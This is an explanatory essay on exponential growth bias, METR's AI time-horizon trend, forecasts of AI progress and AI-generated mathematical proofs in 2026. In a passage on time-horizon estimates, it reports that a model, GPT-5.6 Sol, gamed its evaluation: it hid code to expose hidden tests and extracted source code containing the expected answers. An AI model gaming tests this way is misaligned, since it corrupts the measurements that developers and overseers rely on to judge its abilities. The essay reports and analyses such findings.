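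In the second study, some participants first read a three-sentence warning that cases were doubling every three days and that many people forget how the spread speeds up. Their guesses followed the real curve more closely. In the third, everyone read the current number of cases and the doubling time, then estimated the number 15 days later. Participants who estimated in three-day steps gave final answers 173 percent higher than those who estimated the final number directly. In both studies, the participants who had help also supported social distancing more. Earlier attempts to correct the bias had mostly failed, and Lammers and colleagues suspect that theirs worked because the threat was personal and constantly in the news.

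Doubling every three days for 15 days means a 32-fold increase, but data in Fansher and colleagues show that the epidemic did not keep to that pace. They showed Americans the case counts up to 27 March 2020 and asked them to forecast the total for 5 April. In the week to 27 March, the total had risen from 19,367 to 96,968, doubling almost exactly every three days.

| Forecast for 5 April 2020 | Cases |
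|---|---|
| Average participant | 270,000 |
| Last week's doubling time, extended | About 775,000 |
| Actual | 341,000 |

The average participant's forecast was 21 percent too low, while a faultless exponential extrapolation would have been more than double the actual total. This comparison makes the participants look somewhat better than they were, because Fansher and colleagues excluded 400 people who gave impossible forecasts, such as a total lower than the one already reached, and most of those forecasts were very low. It still shows that working out where a curve goes if it continues, which people do badly, is a separate skill from judging whether it will continue. Arithmetic doesn't help with the second, which depends on events such as the stay-at-home orders that many states were issuing by early April.

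Some of the apparent bias may come from experience. Most real-life growth eventually slows, and Fansher and colleagues note that expecting this can be a reasonable strategy. Schonger and Sele acknowledge in a footnote that logistic models may be better for the long run. The students in Leiden had no such reason to expect a slowdown, because they were told to assume that nothing would interfere, but someone who discounts a real trend could have one.

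Kurzweil's charge is therefore partly justified when applied to people who accept that computing will keep doubling and still expect little to change. It doesn't apply to critics such as Thorstad, Brooks and Modis, who understand exponential growth and give reasons why it might end. Those reasons may be wrong, as Modis's were about transistor counts, but an experiment on students can't refute them.

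### When people expect too much

Far fewer experiments look at the opposite error, overestimation. Fansher and colleagues found it by accident when they repeated their study on 7 April, after the growth had slowed. The average forecast for 16 April was 752,000 cases, and the real total was 678,000. About half the participants still guessed too low, so a minority with very high guesses must have pulled up the average. New participants who later saw the same figures presented as data from an imaginary country showed much the same pattern, which suggests that it came more from the shape of the data than from the news.

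These participants saw growth slowing down, but nobody showed them an upper limit. The study therefore doesn't show whether people would extend a trend beyond a limit they could see, for example by forecasting more smartphone owners than there are people.

Practice with exponential curves can cause overestimates too. Fansher and colleagues describe a 2008 experiment by Mirjam Ebersbach and others in which children extended an exponential curve and a straight line. Those who began with the exponential overestimated the straight line, and those who began with the straight line underestimated the exponential. Adults who have just read about Moore's law might similarly overestimate progress in batteries or medicine, although the experiment didn't test that.

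Kurzweil relies on logarithmic charts, but studies disagree about whether they help people judge exponential growth. In *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, about 2,000 people saw pandemic data on either an ordinary or a logarithmic scale, and those who saw the logarithmic scale made forecasts that were too high and "on average unreasonable". *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* reports that estimates were much more accurate with a logarithmic scale, on which people only have to extend a straight line. A chart like Kurzweil's could therefore correct a reader's tendency to underestimate exponential growth or lead the reader to overestimate it.

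### Repetition and belief

The claim that knowledge doubles every 12 hours has survived without a source, perhaps partly because people have heard it before. Psychologists call the tendency to find repeated statements more believable the illusory truth effect. In 1977 Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino asked college students to rate how sure they were that plausible statements were true, in three sessions two weeks apart. Some of the statements appeared in every session. Their ratings rose from about 4.2 to 4.7 on a seven-point scale, whether they were true or false, while ratings of the others hardly changed.

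In 2015 Lisa Fazio and colleagues found that repetition made people more likely to accept false statements, such as that a sari is the skirt Scotsmen wear, even when they knew the right answer. Each further repetition adds less, however. Aumyo Hassan and Sarah Barber reported in 2021 that belief increased most the second time people saw a statement.

This effect probably helps to explain why readers did not question the 12-hour figure. It explains less about why writers repeated it, because half a point on a seven-point scale is a small effect, and wanting to impress an audience is a stronger reason to repeat a startling number. It also cannot explain how stored data became knowledge and the forecast lost its date, since someone had to misread or shorten the original before anyone could repeat the new version. None of these experiments used doubling times, so applying their results to this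 case is an inference.

Exponential growth bias may do as much to keep people repeating the figure. A person who thinks that growth of 26 percent a day amounts to a fifteenfold rise in a month has no sense of what two doublings a day would produce in a year. The 12-hour claim is impossible, but to that person it only sounds fast. Although Kurzweil blames this bias for people's doubts, here it would make them too willing to believe.

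## AI capability trends and the forecasts built on them

Computer speed and the amount of stored data don't show how much machines can do. Since 2025, the best-known direct measure of AI ability has come from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. METR estimates the length of task at which an AI model succeeds half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs to do it. It found that this length has grown exponentially, and The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* compares METR's chart with Moore's law. Investors now study the chart for signs that the AI boom is speeding up or ending.

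### From timed tasks to a trend

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced a measure called the 50% time horizon. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and take a person anywhere from about a second to many hours.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average and asks them to finish each task as fast as they can. It averages the successful times, using a geometric mean so that one very slow person has less effect. For some tasks it has no reliable human times and uses estimates instead. METR then runs each AI model six times on every task and fits a curve for the model's chance of success, which in simplified form is:

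p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the 50% time horizon (the value of t at which p is one half), and b measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and b is 1, the model has an 80 percent chance on a half-hour task and a 20 percent chance on an eight-hour one. This is a logistic curve, but it describes one model's chances on tasks of different lengths, not growth over time.

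METR plots each leading model's horizon on a logarithmic scale against its release date and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
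| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About one working week |

OpenAI makes the GPT models and Anthropic makes Claude. The first four figures date from January 2026, and METR corrected a mistake in its calculations that March. The last comes from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR published in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months.

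A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, which models usually finish much faster. The model is expected to succeed about half the time across such tasks, but its chances vary from task to task. On tasks of about that length, GPT-5 always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR compares the human times to those of a new hire or freelancer, because an employee who already knows the project would often be faster.

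### How the starting year moves the forecast

Forecasts that extend this trend depend heavily on which models they include. METR (2026) calculated the doubling time from three different starting years. Going from Opus 4.6's 12 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours takes 7.4 doublings, so the three rates give very different dates.

| Models since | Doubling time | Growth per year | Time from 12 to 2,000 hours | Date reached |
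|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 4.0 years | Early 2030 |
| 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold | 2.6 years | Late 2028 |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | 1.8 years | Late 2027 |

The estimate of Opus 4.6's time horizon is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, but the choice of starting year for the trend can affect the forecast even more. With an 89-day doubling time, a true horizon of 5 hours instead of 12 would delay the forecast date for a horizon of one working year by about four months. Switching to a 196-day doubling time delays it by more than two years.

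Forecasters also count the hours in a week, month or year of work differently. Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, started from 12-hour tasks, assumed a seven-month doubling time, and expected week-long tasks in 2028 and year-long ones in 2031. Those dates fit calendar time, with 168 hours in a week and 8,760 in a year. The same trend reaches a 40-hour working week in early 2027. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* uses working time and a four-month doubling time, and reaches month-long tasks (167 hours) by the end of 2027. It calls extending the trends to 2030 irresponsible.

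The trend can also change when METR changes its tasks. In January 2026 METR expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, while GPT-5's rose by 55 percent. Because the estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, the doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131, even though the old and new estimates covered mostly the same models.

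Both the long record and the recent one have advantages as a basis for forecasts. In tests on other technologies, forecasts were more accurate when they used more years of data. But in 2024 companies changed how they train AI models, and earlier growth may be a poor guide to progress with the new methods. So far, forecasts that assume the faster rates have been more accurate. If GPT-6 Astra can handle 40-hour tasks, the time horizon has doubled about every four months since Opus 4.6, though this comparison is rough because METR tested the two models on different tasks.

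METR fits an exponential because it described the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbolic curve. METR doesn't use an S-curve, since growth has not visibly slowed and no one can tell from the early part of an S-curve how near its ceiling is.

### Too few long tasks

To find the 50 percent point, METR needs tasks that a model usually fails. If a model solves most of the longest ones, METR can only guess at its horizon by extending the success curve past them. The January collection had 31 tasks of at least eight hours, but METR had timed people on only five of them. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, just five of the 228 tasks took 16 hours or longer. METR now warns that it can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with those tasks.

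Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, noted that Opus 4.6 doubled the previous record in two months, but that its confidence interval was too wide to show whether progress had sped up. David Rein of METR warned on Twitter, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Results on the longer tasks METR added in November support a fast trend, which makes a statistical fluke less likely.

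Cheating can also make time-horizon estimates unreliable. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited faults in the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. Its estimated time horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR treated such attempts, and METR considered none of the estimates reliable.

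The higher value is 24 times the lower one. That is 4.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress at the fastest of METR's rates. A forecaster who added this one model to the chart could get almost any recent trend by choosing how to score it.

### The Epoch index and the growth of inputs

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks, standardized tests for AI, into one number. The research organization Epoch AI found that AI progress clearly accelerated in 2024, when companies released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Its evidence came mostly from programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers, which makes it easier to train models by trial and error. Epoch AI therefore cautions that progress in other areas may not have sped up as much.

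Epoch AI estimates that the capability index has risen 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI, using its own version of the index, estimates 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). A common rule of thumb equates about five points with one doubling of the time horizon at 80 percent success. The two rates therefore imply doubling times of 4.3 and 3.7 months, close to METR's latest figure. They don't independently confirm that figure, because the rule comes from comparing the index with METR's results. The comparison also shows that steady progress on one scale can be exponential on another, as with chess ratings.

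AI companies have made this progress by using far more computing power and money. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power used to train leading models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, doubling every five or six months. The cost of the most expensive training runs had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. At that rate, if the most expensive run today costs $1 billion, the most expensive run in five years would cost about $80 billion.

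Total spending cannot grow this quickly for long. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for the year, up 77 percent. Five more years at that rate would bring the annual total to $12.6 trillion, roughly two-fifths of current annual US output. Long before then, investors would need to see enormous revenue from AI, and builders would need enough chips, electricity and data centers. If spending slows, the capability trends can continue only if cheaper chips or better methods compensate.

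Some of the recent growth may also have been unusually cheap. Companies train reasoning models partly by trial and error (reinforcement learning). A company that spends 1 percent of its training budget on this can do ten times as much by raising the budget 9 percent. Once it spends half the budget this way, doing ten times as much takes 5.5 times the budget. The philosopher Toby Ord, who has written a series of essays on AI and computing power, expects "appreciable slowing" from 2027, though the November results don't yet show it.

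AI could sustain progress by doing more of the research itself. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes METR's 11-week investigation of this at Anthropic. Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that the company had not simply increased the computing power it used for training at a faster rate, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

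Outsiders can't fully check this conclusion. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano think that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. If they are right, the faster trend is more expensive to sustain, whereas under METR's explanation it depends more on whether AI systems keep getting better at research.

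### What the trend leaves out

Cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and computer scientist Ernest Davis praised the care METR put into its tasks but rejected the idea behind the chart. In Marcus's *The latest AI scaling graph*, they objected to measuring difficulty by human time and to counting a model as capable of a task it fails half the time. They also complained that METR's publicity omitted the careful qualifications in its technical paper.

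Time can be a poor measure of difficulty, since copying out a phone book takes longer than solving a hard riddle. METR addresses this by counting only tasks that people can't easily split into separate pieces. It would treat 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. This rules out tasks like copying a phone book, but two tasks that meet the rule and take the same time may still differ greatly in difficulty.

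METR responds to criticism of the 50 percent standard by saying that horizons at 80 percent success have grown at a similar rate. This supports the trend, but it doesn't show that such models can be used without supervision. In *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), Ord suggested that a model may have a constant chance of going wrong for each minute a task would take a human. If so, its 80 percent horizon is about a third of its 50 percent horizon, and its 99 percent horizon is about a seventieth. A model that can do a 40-hour task half the time would be 99 percent reliable only on tasks of about 35 minutes.

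Even this may be optimistic. METR originally put GPT-5's 50 percent horizon at 137 minutes. From that figure, Ord's rule predicts an 80 percent horizon of 44 minutes, but METR's estimate was 25 minutes.

Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that METR's tasks are too artificial and its human testers too few and unrepresentative. A computer must be able to score every task. None requires working with other people or AI agents, and few penalize mistakes. METR acknowledges these differences from real work and has found that models do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the work as a whole.

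The objection about testers affects the horizons more than the doubling time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the trend while allowing for errors in the human times. If the testers were all too slow by the same factor, every horizon would be too long by that factor, but the trend line would be just as steep. Such an error could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. METR may have given harder tasks to stronger testers, which could change the slope, but this has not been tested.

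METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential trends but very different horizons in areas beyond software and research, such as self-driving and computer use. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by factors of hundreds or thousands, so a week-long horizon in software doesn't mean AI can do a week of any other job. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* had warned in 2025 that METR's original study did not predict machines capable of replacing most workers within five years.

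METR's November update includes tests of less clearly defined tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations for METR's staff, who judged none of them useful, and that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are only two kinds of task, but research often involves choosing what to investigate and judging arguments.

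Records of real work also show lower AI ability than METR's chart does. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used company data to estimate that AI succeeds 80 percent of the time on research tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The equivalent task lengths calculated from the Epoch index were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if ability at real work grew as fast as the benchmark, it would be about a year and a half behind. Naam finds that it is growing much more slowly, so the gap is widening.

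How slowly it is growing depends on the success rate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives estimates for its own research tasks in March and October.

| Human time needed | Success in March | Success in October |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

A curve like METR's, fitted to these two rows, puts the 50 percent horizon at about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, doubling about every five months. The 80 percent horizon hardly grows over the same period, from about 13 minutes to 16. Two rows are very little to fit a curve to, and OpenAI's researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to AI. But the calculation suggests that both sides could be right, because models may be completing many more long tasks while failing a persistent share of short ones.

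METR has also tried measuring ability in dollars. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test in which six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model, each with up to $10,000 to spend. METR compared their progress with that of volunteers, whose work it valued at about $2,500 per 1 percent improvement. Each model was better value than people only up to a certain budget, which ranged from $0 to $3,300. The two best models made the training 1 and 1.5 percent faster. This measure includes the cost of failed ideas, which a time horizon leaves out, but the test covered only one project, which people had already optimized heavily.

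### How recent forecasts fared

Forecasters have often underestimated benchmark scores. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts for several benchmarks. The forecasters expected the best model to score about 13 percent on competition mathematics problems by mid-2022, but it scored 50 percent. They also underestimated progress on a broad test of knowledge, but overestimated it on a test of resistance to deliberately misleading images.

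More recently, the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and people with strong forecasting records, reported the same tendency in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026). It concluded from recent benchmark results that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. Benchmarks have also quickly become too easy. METR doubled its number of long tasks in January 2026, but by May it was warning that the best models had outgrown them. Epoch AI's hardest mathematics problems remained a useful test for little more than a year.

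People who study these trends professionally have also underestimated progress. In an informal poll, METR staff gave an average probability of 29 percent that the 50 percent horizon would pass 32 hours by the end of 2026. METR's November figure, about a working week, is already above that. One unlikely outcome doesn't make the probability wrong, but Zvi gives another example in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 during 2026, but METR's estimate for Anthropic was about two.

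*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, erred in the other direction. It describes AI automating AI research during 2027 and becoming far more capable than people soon afterwards. One of its curves had the 80 percent time horizon reaching four hours by the end of 2025. When GPT-5 reached only 25 minutes that August, a commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (2025) called this strong evidence against the curve. Another noted that the best score on a coding benchmark was 75 percent, short of the scenario's 85.

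The commenters were right that AI was behind schedule, but it soon made up much of the difference. Claude Mythos Preview reached four hours in early 2026, only a few months late. The AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025 and found that progress on the measurable ones had run at about 65 percent of the expected pace, at which a year of predicted progress takes about 18 months.

A forecast can come close to the early data and still rest on a doubtful formula. The blogger titotal criticized the AI 2027 forecast's formula in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025). In one version of the model, each doubling of the time horizon takes 10 percent less time than the last. If the first doubling takes four months, all the later ones together take only 36 more, so the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months.

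If each doubling takes less time than the last, the starting point hardly matters. An AI with a one-hour horizon would reach 2,000 hours in 27 months, and one that started a thousand times lower, at 3.6 seconds, would need only eight months more. If every doubling took four months, the lower start would add 40 months. The forecast date therefore depends mainly on the assumption that doublings keep getting shorter.

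Defenders of that assumption argue that someone who can manage a six-month project needs few new skills to manage a year-long one. This is plausible for people, but nobody has measured whether it holds for AI on projects that long. The group that made the forecasts has since revised them.

By late 2026, judgments of the scenario depended on what people compared it with. Zvi reads METR's Anthropic report as evidence that AI is speeding up AI research several months ahead of the scenario's schedule. Naam compares the scenario's task lengths with real work inside AI companies and finds them more than 100 times too long. Other optimistic forecasts have also done poorly when compared with real work. In 2025 Marcus and Davis quoted a prediction that within 12 months AI would do a reasonable job on most of the messiest cognitive tasks longer than an hour. About 18 months later, OpenAI's agents still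 failed at more than half of the company's research tasks that take a person two to four hours.

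## Whether answers are outrunning questions: mathematics in 2026

In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, produced largely by an unreleased model. At the time, its agents were still failing at more than half of the company's longer research tasks. Mathematics is the closest available test of the claim that answers will come faster than people can ask questions, because mathematicians keep public lists of open problems, a correct proof settles a question permanently, and computers can check a sufficiently detailed proof. Biologists and historians have no comparable way to count the questions they have settled.

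### Posing, answering, checking and understanding

A mathematical result involves posing a question, answering it, checking the answer and understanding why it is true. For most of history, people could check a proof only by following its reasoning, so checking and understanding went together. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* explains that software can now do the checking, so mathematicians can know that a proof is correct before anyone understands its ideas.

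Most of this software is built around Lean, a programming language for writing proofs. A small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms or from something already proved. Lean confirms that the code proves the statement as written, but someone still has to check that the statement matches the intended question. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If the person typing it in counted 1 as a prime, Lean would accept a correct proof of the wrong claim. Lean also doesn't check whether a result is new, important or properly credited.

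### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

OpenAI released the manuscripts on 6 October, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. The average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

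If each family answers one problem, the release covers about 9 percent of the problems the model attempted. The model's success rate could be lower, because some of the published proofs may be wrong, or higher, because OpenAI may have left out correct answers it considered minor. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland, quoted in Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), wants the company to also publish the problems its model failed to solve.

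A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and revised 14. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. These 17 manuscripts were only about 2 percent of the total, but outsiders had barely begun reading, so the figure is a poor guide to how many errors remain. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42 percent of the main results had a Lean version. Sutherland expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but he also expects errors, possibly serious ones, in some of the proofs that Lean has not checked.

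Experts who read the papers disagreed about their quality. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 in his own field, number theory, and found seven relevant. Only one was verified in Lean. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), Melissa Lee describes a senior colleague who found one of his favorite problems among those solved. He told her that as a journal editor he would have thrown the paper straight in the bin. Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, thought the papers he saw cited other people's work well. Citation had been a problem with the ten results OpenAI released in August. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting used recent ideas without proper credit.

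Several mathematicians suspected that the model had made up some of the questions in the release, because these were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that anyone at OpenAI seemed unlikely to have thought of them. OpenAI did not reply when Scientific American asked. If the mathematicians are right, the release includes answers to questions that no person had asked. That is the closest anything in this record comes to the popular prediction, although the model would have supplied the questions as well as the answers.

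### Sixty-eight Erdős problems

OpenAI decided which results to publish after seeing them, whereas Epoch AI chose its problems in advance and counted the failures. Thomas Bloom has cataloged 1,217 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, and 652 of them were still open when the test began. For Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Bloom selected 68 open problems that he considered both important and difficult. An AI model had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, in a single attempt, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time.

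Epoch AI tested five models. An early version of GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, for $218 and $247, and the other four models solved none. Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts with larger budgets, which brought its total to five. All the attempts cost more than $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 per solved problem. Astra never solved three of the five for less than $300, so they were beyond the original budget. Most of the remaining problems had two to five attempts each, 172 in total, and every attempt failed.

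By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), and many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release. That is a quarter of the problems in about three months. The 17 includes solutions by anyone at any price, so it isn't directly comparable with the score of two out of 68, which one model achieved at a fixed price.

The fixed-budget score also reflects the work of translating a proof into Lean. In May an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture in 18 pages. A later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to prove from scratch a deep theorem that the paper could cite but that was missing from Lean's library. A model might find the right idea for one of the 68 problems and still run out of money before finishing the code.

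### Claims on the Millennium Prize Problems

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven problems. Mathematicians had solved only one before 2026. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to another, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid motion. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to write it in Lean and verify it.

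Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on the same problem. They alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which the company denied. More than 8,000 people signed a statement complaining that OpenAI had rushed the announcement without properly citing earlier work.

On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster published a 79-page paper with a result that Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* describes as stronger than OpenAI's. They claim that a fluid that starts out calm can reach infinite speed without any outside force. This infinity would exist only in the equations, but it would be a true one, reached at a finite time as in hyperbolic growth. When Hindustan Times reported on the paper, the two had not yet released a numerical certificate that the proof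 depends on.

The same day, Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the best-known open problem in mathematics. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all the important zeros of a certain function lie on one line. If he was right, the prime numbers are spread out about as evenly as they could be. Alpöge released a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean code. Someone reading one line per second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to finish.

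Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes the note at length. Alpöge had found a way to combine two ideas in a simpler setting and guided Claude toward a similar situation in the full problem. Their argument descends from one Stepanov used for a version of the hypothesis in a different kind of number system. Stepanov relied on multiplicity, the number of times a function is zero at the same point, which is hard to imitate with whole numbers. Building on the simpler setting, Alpöge and Claude considered imitating it with a chain of transformations called theta lifts, and Claude suggested how long the chain should be. Studying the primes up to a million would require about a thousand links, the square root of a million. Alpöge admitted that he had not mastered Claude's parts of the argument and that his summary of them might make no sense.

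The proof was checked much faster than anyone could have read it. On 21 November the organization that develops Lean and the group behind its main library, Mathlib, certified both the statement and the proof. Their joint statement, quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), describes several independent proof checkers, two of which have been formally proven never to accept an incorrect proof. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that two comparison tools also confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly the statement already in Mathlib. Sutherland found that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

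Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains why using one program to check another isn't circular. Claude produces text by statistical methods and can make mistakes, whereas Lean's kernel applies fixed logical rules. Programmers have also written versions of the kernel in several languages, and the same bug is unlikely to appear in all of them.

In IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Oxford mathematician James Maynard says he is "super excited" but notes that no human yet fully understands the proof. Datta (2026), in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*, reports that one team has cut the proof to about 76,000 lines of code. If so, more than 99 percent of the original code was unnecessary, and people may eventually be able to read what remains.

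| Result | Computer check | What people have established |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 722 manuscripts | Lean versions of about 42% of main results | OpenAI withdrew 3 and revised 14; experts have examined only a small share |
| Astra's five Erdős solutions | All five passed Epoch AI's Lean checks | Mathematicians had not yet assessed the ideas when Epoch AI announced them |
| OpenAI on Navier–Stokes | OpenAI wrote and checked a Lean version | The dispute over credit continues |
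| Alpöge and Buckmaster on Navier–Stokes | Depends on a certificate still unreleased in late November | No outside confirmation reported by then |
| Alpöge and Claude on the Riemann hypothesis | Several independent checkers accept it | Outside experts confirmed the statement; nobody fully understands the proof |

The Clay Institute hasn't decided whether to award the prize for the Riemann hypothesis. It requires a qualifying publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, and its president notes that the rules predate AI. Alessandro Maria Masullo has also released a draft proof of more than 900 pages, written without AI, but he says it is far from ready.

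Few people expected the Riemann hypothesis to be solved this soon. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Experienced forecasters gave a 10 percent chance that anyone would solve another Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2026.

### Proofs waiting for readers

Suppose an expert needs two weeks to check one manuscript. Checking OpenAI's 722 manuscripts would then take 1,444 weeks, or about 28 person-years. Two working weeks are about 80 hours, roughly 27 times the three hours of computing used for an average result. Checking could actually take minutes for an obviously wrong paper and months for a difficult one.

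Such a backlog of unread proofs shows that output exceeds checking capacity, but not that output is growing, exponentially or otherwise. If 28 experts can check 722 manuscripts a year and AI companies publish a steady 1,000, the backlog grows by 278 a year. After ten years it would reach 2,780 manuscripts, which is almost four years' work.

Lean can reduce the amount of checking left to experts. If it covered 42 percent of the manuscripts, experts would need about 16 person-years to check the rest, plus the time needed to confirm the formal statements. As models get better at writing Lean, they could check nearly everything they produce. People would still have to decide which results are worth learning and then learn them.

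An answer can also become outdated before anyone reads it. One of OpenAI's October manuscripts claimed that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros in a certain region, which would have been a major advance. Forty-five days later, Alpöge's proof ruled out zeros there and almost everywhere else. Anyone who had spent those weeks studying the manuscript might have learned useful methods, but its question was no longer open.

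A proof can be useful before anyone understands it. Mathematicians have written hundreds of papers and books about what follows if the Riemann hypothesis is true, and they can now treat those consequences as proved. But as Tao said in March, people prize such problems partly because a solution should require a new kind of mathematics or an unexpected connection between old kinds. Mathematicians can't build on those new ideas until someone extracts them from millions of lines of code.

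*The End of Mathematics* (Litt, 2026) describes how mathematical output could explode while progress stalls. Daniel Litt, a mathematician in Toronto, presented it at an OpenAI workshop whose participants took for granted that AI would become far better than people at mathematics. He says the scenario isn't a prediction, and he expects mathematicians to adapt.

Litt's scenario begins with existing trends. Mathematicians are posting many more papers in combinatorics each week than in 2021, with smaller rises in other fields. Different groups also keep solving the same problems. Three groups proved a conjecture by Uriel Feige in very similar ways at almost the same time, and two disclosed that AI had found the proof. Litt thinks such duplicates add little beyond showing that current models can solve the problem.

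Litt argues that if universities keep rewarding people for publishing papers and solving conjectures, the best career strategy will be to let AI pick conjectures, solve them and check the work. An author could produce several correct papers a day without learning anything, and few people would read them. In his scenario, by 2029 models also build theories and pose conjectures, and it is unclear who engages with the results or how the next generation learns.

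Litt expects that many mistakes in older work will be found and repaired once it is easy to translate proofs into Lean. He doubts that people must always check whether the formal statements are right, because he sees no reason models couldn't do that too. But he already knows of cases where the formal proof differs from the written one in ways readers might miss. In such cases, mathematicians could trust that a theorem is true without being able to trust the published explanation.

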